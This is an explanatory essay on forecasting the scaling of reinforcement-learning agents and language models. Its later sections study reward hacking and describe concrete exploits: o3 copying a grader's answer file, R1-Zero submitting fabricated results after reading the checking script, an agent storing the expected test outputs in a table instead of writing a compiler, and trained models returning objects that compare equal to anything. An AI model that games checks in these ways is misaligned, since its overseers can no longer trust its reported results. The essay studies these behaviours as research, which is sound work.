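In XLand, DeepMind's 2021 project, Stooke and colleagues built each task from a world (a landscape with objects in it), a game that gives every player a goal, and the policies of the other players. A program builds the goals by combining simple conditions, such as being near a sphere, holding a cube or seeing an opponent, with "and", "or" and "not". Hide-and-seek needs only one condition per player. The seeker earns reward while it sees the hider, and the hider earns reward the rest of the time. The rules allow more than 10^37 two-player games. The agent receives its goal as an input, so a single policy can play all of them.

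Games differ in how much reward they offer. A goal the agent can satisfy at once may be worth nearly 900 points, while one that takes most of the episode to reach may be worth 100. A plain average therefore mostly reflects the games that offer the most reward, and it can hide complete failure on a rare kind of game. The worst score is no better a measure, because it stays at zero if even one game is impossible.

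Stooke and colleagues instead divided the agent's score on each game by a reference score, the best that a mixture of already trained agents could achieve. They then recorded every percentile of the results from 0 to 50. A 10th percentile of 0.8 means the agent reaches at least 80 percent of the reference score on 90 percent of the games. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more.

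Suppose agent A matches the reference score on 60 percent of games and scores zero on the rest, while agent B reaches 55 percent of the reference score on every game. The averages are 0.60 and 0.55, so A looks slightly better. By the percentile rule neither is better, because A has the higher median and B has the higher 10th percentile. A forecaster has to decide which of these statistics to predict, since they can grow at very different rates.

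### Why a fixed set of training tasks failed

Most randomly generated games are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from. Before using a game for training, Stooke and colleagues' system had the agent play it ten times and compared the results with those of a policy that acts at random. It kept the game if the agent rarely scored very high and usually beat the random policy, and if the random policy did badly. With one possible group of settings, for example, the system would reject a game if, in any of the ten plays, the agent earned more than 450 points or failed to beat the random policy by 2.

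The right settings change as the agent improves, so the researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own settings. When one agent scored higher than another on the tracked percentiles, they replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changed the copy's settings. Over time the training games became more competitive and the opponents stronger, although nobody had programmed that progression.

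Training ran for five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for repeatedly achieving a goal and then undoing it. This encouraged them to move things around, which an agent that is already collecting reward has little reason to do. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

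| Result on the test games | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of the normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100 percent because the final agent outscored the agents that set the reference. The final agent earned nothing in 5 percent of games, but these were impossible even for people. Some, for example, require an opponent to pick something up. Between the two generations, the share of games with any reward rose by only 4 points, while the 10th percentile more than tripled. Someone who looked only at the first measure would have concluded that the agents had almost stopped improving.

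The choice of training games mattered more than anything else the researchers tested in the later generations. Drawing games at random instead of filtering them lowered the 10th percentile by about 65 percent, while removing the copying between agents lowered it by about 20 percent. The difference was even larger early in training. With both filtering and the special exploration reward, agents earned some reward in 84 percent of games after 16 billion steps. Agents with neither learned nothing useful because, like language models that fail every attempt, they had too little success to learn from.

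Filtering also makes forecasting harder. A larger agent learns faster, so the filter gives it harder games sooner, and after the same number of steps the large and small agents have practised on different tasks. The scaling curve therefore depends on both the agent and the filter. If a laboratory changes how it selects tasks for the large run, the small runs become much weaker evidence.

The agents' methods changed between generations as well. In one test, an agent earned reward while it was not holding a sphere and the sphere was off the floor at the bottom of a slope. The generation 4 agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward during each short fall. The generation 5 agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down. It often pinned the sphere against a wall and then earned reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

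A single success can also be hard to interpret. Stooke and colleagues put an agent in a world with no ramps, where it had to reach an object on a higher floor. It threw things around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then fixed the slab in place with a freezing gadget and walked up. They write that the agent may have been looking for a ramp, or may just have had a habit of disturbing its surroundings when it didn't know what to do. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a world with nothing to throw.

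### More tasks and larger networks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA, an agent trained in an extended version of XLand where objects could react with each other. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often could not see these rules, so it had to experiment. It got several trials at each task. The world reset between trials, but the agent's memory carried over. Its network stayed fixed on new tasks, so any improvement came from what it remembered. With more trials, it improved on more than 80 percent of the test tasks.

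The team trained networks of different sizes and plotted −log(1 − *S*) against the logarithm of size, where *S* is the score relative to an agent with extra training on the test tasks. The points lay roughly on straight lines. A straight line on this chart means that

$$1 - S \approx k\,N^{-\beta}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *k* and β are constants. The shortfall from a perfect score shrinks as a power of size, much as the reducible loss does in language models. Larger networks helped more when the agent had more trials, and they helped more on the hard end of the test set (the 20th percentile) than on the median. One exponent therefore can't describe how AdA scales. It depends on the number of trials and on which tasks the forecaster cares about.

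The exponent also depends on which parameters are counted. The Transformer, the main part of the network, ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a 44-fold increase, while the whole agent ranged from 41 million to 533 million, a 13-fold increase. Measuring the same gains against the whole agent's parameter count gives an exponent about one and a half times as large. The Adaptive Agents Team also notes that all sizes started by imitating the same small teacher, that none had finished improving, and that the largest network wasn't always the best choice for a given amount of compute.

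The number of tasks mattered too. The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games). At the same network size, agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the larger of two networks gained more. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. If so, a forecast for a larger network could be too optimistic unless the pool grows too.

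Two pool sizes are too few to determine the shape of the curve, so it's unclear whether another 125-fold increase would help as much, or at all. It's also unclear whether the extra worlds or the extra games mattered, because the larger pool had more of both.

The number of tasks is a poor measure of what they contain. In another experiment, the team kept the number of tasks the same but made them more complex, and found that simple tasks could limit how much agents gained from a larger network. People passed a test that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA failed it. Situations like that were extremely rare in XLand, even among billions of tasks. To predict whether a larger pool will help with a particular skill, it helps to know how often the new tasks require it.

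### The same training with opposite results

Researchers can also train a language model on one subject and test it on others. Cheng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, two models of similar size from different developers. They trained both on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Qwen improved much more in mathematics. Its score on one competition test rose from 14.3 to 33.1 percent, while Gemma's rose from 25.9 to 28.4 percent.

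The researchers also gave the models 14 tests outside mathematics. On 8 of them, one model improved and the other got worse, though some of these changes were small. The table shows 7 of the tests, but its averages cover all 14.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
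| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 38.2 | 41.6 | 46.8 | 47.6 |

A large gain on CoQA raised Gemma's average, even though the model got worse on 10 of the 14 tests. Without CoQA, Gemma's average would have fallen by about 1 point, and Qwen's average gain would have shrunk from 3.4 points to 0.5.

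Qwen's decline in tool use shows how a score can fall without the model losing the underlying skill. In one problem, the model had to make a single, correctly formatted tool call to get facts about axolotls. The original model made the call and stopped. After mathematics training, the model made the same call but no longer stopped there. It invented further interaction with the tool and repeated the call, so the checker marked it wrong.

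Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming and also raised its competition mathematics score from 33.1 to 46.2. Its tool-use score fell slightly further, to 20.6. Each mixture was run only once, so generalising from these results would be risky. The models also had different starting points, since Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen was a base model. The experiment shows that success in mathematics does not determine how a model performs on other tasks, but it does not show which difference between the models caused their results to differ.

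### How training on one task changes another

Cheng and colleagues explain the opposite results with their theory that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to choose strategies that worked in training. The change spreads to new tasks that the model represents in a similar way. With one training problem and two strategies, A and B, the theory reduces to

$$o_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}} = o_{\text{new}}^{\text{before}} \times \left(\frac{o_{\text{train}}^{\text{after}}}{o_{\text{train}}^{\text{before}}}\right)^{c}$$

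where *o* is the odds of choosing A over B. The exponent *c* measures how much the new task overlaps with the training problem in the model's internal representation. At *c* = 0 the training has no effect on the new task.

For example, let A be algebraic simplification and B a search through every case. Only A works on the training problem, and training raises its probability from 50 to 90 percent, which multiplies the odds by 9. If *c* is 1, a model that originally chose A 30 percent of the time on a new task now chooses it 79 percent of the time. Assuming that the right strategy always succeeds, the success rate rises from 30 to 79 percent if the new task needs algebra, and falls from 70 to 21 percent if it needs a search. If *c* is 0.5, the odds only triple, and the model chooses A 56 percent of the time.

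A forecaster would therefore need to know which strategies training will reward, which ones the new task needs, how strongly the model already prefers each, and how much the tasks overlap. Two models trained on the same problems can still differ in their existing preferences and in how much the tasks overlap, which would explain why Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions. The results fit this explanation but don't test it against others, because Cheng and colleagues didn't predict the 14 changes from measurements made before training.

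The theory also helps explain why imitation can cause more forgetting. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that earns reward and keeps their relative probabilities the same, while imitation strengthens only the strategies in the examples. When trained to copy 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tests and Qwen on 10.

Cheng and colleagues looked directly for changes in strategy by collecting 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after the mathematics training. Another language model grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search in all 16 answers.

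About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that training created new strategies. If the original model used a strategy 5 percent of the time, that strategy would still have a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

### When more attempts change the answer

Cheng and colleagues found that training sometimes left a model able to solve fewer problems even with many attempts, as might be expected if it used fewer strategies. In other cases, the model could solve more. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved with one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. BoxNet is a reasoning task that the original models rarely solved, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

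| Test and model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34 | 51 |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16 | 30 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90 | 83 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 | 24.0 | 77 | 83 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 | 20.5 | 67 | 60 |

On BoxNet, Gemma became less likely to succeed on a single attempt but solved nearly twice as many problems when given 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen became more likely to succeed on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many. As with the chess networks, the single-attempt score was a poor predictor of the results with many attempts.

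Both results can follow from the same theory. Suppose a problem needs strategy B, which the model chooses in 0.3 percent of attempts, giving it a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If training divides the odds of B by 9, that chance falls to 29 percent. If the problem instead needs strategy A, which the model chooses in only 0.01 percent of attempts, multiplying the odds by 9 raises the chance of a success in 1,024 attempts from 10 to 60 percent. Problems like these hardly affect the average single-attempt success rate, so that rate can rise whether they become easier or harder to solve. Training can also increase the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts without teaching it any new strategy.

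The AIME differences are weak evidence on their own because each test has only 30 questions. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 could easily be due to chance. It came from two questions, one of which the original model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

After training on both mathematics and programming, Qwen's single-attempt score on CodeContests rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 238 to 228 out of 377. It solved 12 new problems but no longer solved 22 others. One of those 22 was to add up the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. The trained model failed every time because all its programs were too slow.

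### New strategies in hide-and-seek

Tasks can also become more varied as competing agents change the problems their opponents face. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned it otherwise. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents were not directly rewarded for using objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

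| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
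| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy. Nothing in the agents' behaviour up to then pointed to riding boxes, which appeared about 270 million episodes later. It worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. Someone might have found this quirk by examining the simulation's rules, but could not have found it by extending a reward curve.

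The reward was also a poor record of what the agents had learned. One team's gain from a better strategy is the other team's loss, and a new skill may have little visible effect on the reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock every box, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues tracked the strategies by measuring how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

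These stages came with longer training, not larger networks, but batch size also mattered. Agents trained with a batch size of 32,000 needed only slightly more episodes to reach the ramp-locking stage than those trained with the standard 64,000, but training never converged at 16,000 or 8,000. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers randomised the environment less. A forecast based on small runs in simple environments could therefore have missed several stages.

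### Jumps in deeper networks

A similar change can appear when researchers enlarge the network. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach whatever goal they were given, such as a position in a maze. The agents learned which future states tend to follow from an action and chose actions likely to lead to the goal. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers, but the researchers tried up to 1,024. They measured how many of 1,000 time steps each agent spent near its goal.

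Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers for a four-legged robot in a large maze and at 64 layers for a human-shaped robot in a U-shaped maze. With enough layers, performance reached 2 to 5 times that of 4-layer networks on tasks with a robot arm and more than 50 times on tasks with the human-shaped robot.

Deeper networks also changed how the robots moved. On a simpler task with the human-shaped robot, a 4-layer network made it fall or throw itself towards the goal, and a 16-layer network made it walk upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer network still collapsed at the wall between the robot and its goal, while a 256-layer network vaulted over it or sat on it and wriggled across. The maze score jumped at 64 layers, before the most striking change in behaviour, so a forecaster can't use either change to predict when the other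 will happen.

Some of the sharpness may come from the measure, which gives no credit for getting most of the way to the goal. Wang and colleagues also usually doubled the depth from one network to the next, so a jump "at 8 layers" could begin anywhere between 5 and 8. But a robot that starts to walk instead of falling has changed its method, even if a smoother score were used.

The number of parameters was a poor guide to these gains. A network with 4 very wide layers had about 35 million parameters, compared with about 2 million for one with 32 narrow layers. With the human-shaped robot, even an 8-layer narrow network outperformed the 4-layer wide one. Larger training batches helped deep networks but made little difference in shallow ones. A researcher who only widened 4-layer networks would have seen modest gains and underestimated what a much smaller but deeper network could do.

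## Predicting when an agent will exploit its reward

With a larger network or longer training, an agent may find a new method that earns more reward but serves its designers worse. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the reward that training measures and the result the designers want, and the result can suddenly get worse while the reward keeps rising. In several simulations, small agents showed no sign of a failure that appeared in larger ones. But in one kind of language model training, the result worsened along a smooth curve that researchers could fit. Studies of language model agents seem to conflict on whether stronger models exploit their rewards more, largely because researchers count different things as exploitation.

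### What makes a reward exploitable

Designers usually can't write down everything they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, a substitute that a program can calculate. The true reward is what they would score if they could. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or even while lowering it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition for when this can happen. Write *J*₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy and *J*₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

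$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

An agent that moves from π to π′ improves its proxy reward and lowers its true reward.

In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 proxy points and 2 true points.

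Wrong weights can cause the same problem. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are actually worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a higher score to the attic and bedroom together than to the kitchen alone, even though the two are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxy for the attic and bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, averages 0.5 proxy points and 1.5 true points. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises to 1 while its true score falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent may use any randomized policy, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

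Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but training may never reach the harmful policy. Whether it does depends on which policies the agent can find, and a larger network or longer training can let it find more.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how exploitation changes as agents become more capable. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on the true reward. They mainly varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

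| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
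| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden cases phase transitions. At some level of capability, the agent adopts a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply.

Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a fall in true reward. Another four measured something different from what the designers cared about, and three of these led to a fall. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that substituting a different quantity is riskier than giving the right one the wrong weight.

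In one of the traffic simulations, cars on a slip road join a busy highway. Most cars follow a model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The highway cars no longer had to slow down, and because they far outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed rose. The average journey time rose too, because the people in the stopped cars were left waiting.

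An agent that stops its car instead of merging can raise both average speed and average journey time. In an invented example, twenty cars each have 2,700 metres to travel, and the agent controls one of them. If it merges, all twenty travel at 27 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. If it stops, the other nineteen travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 90 seconds, while the stopped car waits until the simulation ends after 600 seconds. Stopping raises average speed from 27 to 28.5 metres per second and average journey time from 100 to 115.5 seconds.

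The other failures are more debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward included a penalty for the political damage of restricting people when few are visibly ill. Without that penalty, the larger agents' policy looks good. In the insulin simulation, larger agents gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward was the cost to the patient. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger agent's treatment still cost more overall.

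In Riverraid, a flawed proxy reward was harmless. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

Pan and colleagues made agents more capable by training them for longer as well as by enlarging their networks. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Larger networks had caused no such fall with this kind of proxy, so a test that varies only network size can miss an exploit that appears with longer training.

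The agent in the traffic simulation was given finer control over its acceleration, and the agent in the COVID simulation was given more test results. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both simulations while the true reward fell, though only slightly in the COVID simulation. A forecaster who tracked only the proxy reward would have missed the decline.

### Why small agents may give no warning

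If none of the small agents use an exploit, their scores contain no information about it. In the invented example below, an agent can follow an honest strategy or an exploit, and training settles on whichever earns more proxy reward. Larger networks are better at both. The honest strategy earns as much true reward as proxy reward, while the exploit always earns a true reward of 10.

| Relative network size | Proxy reward of the honest strategy | Proxy reward of the exploit | Proxy reward the agent earns | True reward the agent earns |
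|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 100 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 10 |

A straight line through the results for the first three agent sizes predicts that the proxy and true rewards will both be 75 at the fourth. The prediction is off by 5 points for the proxy reward and 65 for the true reward. Training more small agents wouldn't improve the prediction, because the exploit doesn't affect the results until it earns more proxy reward than the intended strategy.

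A researcher could get a warning by measuring the exploit directly. In the traffic simulation, a simple program could have held the car on the slip road and recorded the average speed, without any training. But somebody would have had to think of the exploit first. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked on them, in some cases by exploiting a loophole in the reward.

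Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward isn't enough either. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two rewards over 30 episodes, for both barely trained and trained agents. It was mostly strong and positive, even where larger agents exploited the proxy. The correlation depends on the situations an agent gets into, so it may not hold for an agent that behaves differently. In the merging example, however, the correlation was negative, so this check might have exposed the flaw.

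### A decline that follows a curve

True reward can also decline smoothly. The best-known case comes from training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement so that the true reward would be easy to measure. Smaller reward models, trained on the large model's preferences, served as the proxy reward.

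They measured how far training had moved the language model with a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. To calculate the KL divergence, one takes the ratio between the probabilities that the trained and original models give to an answer, and averages the logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

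where α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks where its derivative, α − β ln *d* − β, is zero:

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at a distance of 4.5, with a gain of 1.8, and the gain falls back to zero at a distance of 12.2. Whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at *e* (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

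Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward then followed *d*(α − β*d*), which peaks at *d* = α/(2β).

Early measurements can show that a peak is coming here, because each further step adds less true reward well before the peak. But the predicted peak is sensitive to the constants. If β is 0.36 instead of 0.4, a 10 percent error, the peak in the example moves from 4.5 to 5.9, which is 32 percent further.

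The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so small reward models can help predict the peak for a larger one. Language model size mattered less. In a comparison of two sizes, the larger model gained less from training but was no more prone to overoptimisation. All these forecasts require measuring the true reward, which is much more expensive when people have to do it.

The decline is probably smooth because a language model can raise its score from a reward model in many small ways, such as writing slightly longer answers, and each makes the answers a little worse. By contrast, a car on a slip road has only two main options, so its behaviour changes all at once.

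### Do stronger language models exploit more?

Language model agents have many more possible exploits, since they can read files, run programs and edit code. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The jobs have honest solutions but leave shortcuts open. In one job, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader and copied them in two calls. In another job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that it never loaded the model, and submitted made-up results with an empty model file.

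R1-Zero exploited a shortcut in 13.9 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5), compared with 0.6 percent (0.1 to 2.6) for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families. After pre-training, R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. Thaman considers this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation, but not a test of reinforcement learning alone, because the models' entire post-training differed.

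The DeepSeek models are the same size, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of scale. Ability doesn't explain the exploit rates in the rest of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks with no recorded exploits, while o3 completed 87.9 percent and had an exploit rate of 11.8 percent.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, seem to find that stronger models exploit less. Their agents build whole programs from a written specification, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An agent can run a visible set of tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set of tests checks whether the features work together. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates:

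$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with better scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. For every tenfold increase in the length of the program, the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

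Some large gaps came from deliberate exploits. One agent was supposed to write a C compiler but instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

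Zhao and colleagues found that such exploits were rare. More often, the features of a program worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not use columns that came from joining two tables. Weaker models would probably write more programs like this even if they never tried to game the tests.

A model can therefore exploit more and still have a smaller gap. For example, two models might both pass every visible test. The weaker one never cheats but passes only 60 percent of the hidden tests, so its gap is 40 points. The stronger one cheats in a tenth of its runs and passes no hidden tests in those, but it passes 95 percent of them in the rest, so its average gap is 14.5 points.

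### Training on a loophole

Neither benchmark involved training the models it tested. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an exploitable reward, the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite. There were three ways to pass tests without solving the problem, including returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests but less than 0.1 on a complete suite.

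After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in 8 percent of its solutions, one with 7 billion in 48 percent, and one with 14 billion in 65 percent. Models from three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters hacked at rates between 45 and 50 percent, so the high rate was not specific to one family.

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, but only one of the models is below the supposed threshold, and the results fit a steady rise about as well. The hack rate rose by 60 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and by 56 points between 7 and 14 billion. With a threshold at 5 billion, a model with 3 billion parameters might hack in about 8 percent of its solutions, whereas a straight line against the logarithm of size predicts 26 percent. Testing models between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters would help settle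 the question.

Within a single run, exploitation appeared gradually enough to give some warning. As the 14-billion-parameter model trained, its score on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, but its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate stayed above 25 percent only from about step 164 onward. Between those steps, more of the model's solutions passed the incomplete tests but only part of the complete suite. Someone who ran the complete tests regularly could have seen the problem about 60 steps before hacking became common.

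Beigi and colleagues also showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each solved the problem, whether limited tests would accept it, and why. The model got better at explaining the hacks before it began to use them often. Some saved versions explained hacks well but hacked in less than 5 percent of their solutions. Twenty steps later, their hack rate had risen to 37 percent. Versions that explained hacks badly but already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of their solutions had a hack rate of 25 percent after another twenty steps.

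This is promising for short forecasts, but the researchers knew the three loopholes in advance and could tailor their questions to them. How well a model understands a hack also doesn't determine how often it uses it. An instruction-trained Llama 3 explained the hacks better than any other model in the comparison, yet hacked less than the other instruction-trained models.

### Why the results differ

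The three studies count different things and compare different models.

| Study | What counts as exploitation | Did the models train on the loophole? | What differs between the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Using a shortcut, even if the answer is right | No | Training after pre-training | 0.6% and 13.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing more visible tests than hidden ones | No | General ability | Smaller gap in stronger models |
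| Beigi and colleagues | Passing incomplete tests while failing nearly all complete ones | Yes | Size | Higher rate in larger models |

Many cases would count as exploits in only one of the studies. Thaman's benchmark counts o3's copied answers as an exploit, but a comparison of test scores would not, because the answers were correct. The database with the poor grouping code adds 65 points to a gap in SpecBench, but it would not count as a hack under Beigi and colleagues' definition, because it passed more than a tenth of the hidden tests and used no forbidden shortcut.

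A model's exploit rate depends on the opportunities in its test environment as well as on the model itself. When Thaman closed off shortcuts, for example by removing the grader's files and protecting the checking scripts, the average exploit rate across models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

Closing only some loopholes is less effective if training continues. Beigi and colleagues took a model that already hacked in 40 percent of its solutions and blocked two of its three methods. With further training, the model relied mostly on the remaining method, and its use of that method reached 49 to 61 percent, depending on which one they left open. When they switched the reward to the complete tests, the hack rate fell to 3 percent. After they switched back, the rate returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A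 model can therefore have a low hack rate even though it has already learned an exploit.

Stronger models may also exploit less because honest solutions are easier for them. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero. The increase for Opus is too small to be conclusive by itself, but the pattern across the models is clear. If the difficulty of honest work drives exploitation, a stronger model should exploit less on the same tasks. It may still exploit just as much in practice, because people give stronger models harder work.

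Larger models hacked more in the study by Beigi and colleagues, even though they were presumably also better at solving the problems honestly, so a greater need to hack can't explain the result. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a hack that the model sometimes finds, just as it can only teach an honest skill if the model has some early successes. Greater ability may therefore make hacks easier to find but less necessary, and the overall effect depends on the tasks and the training. None of the three studies varied model size and task difficulty separately, so they can't show how large each effect is.

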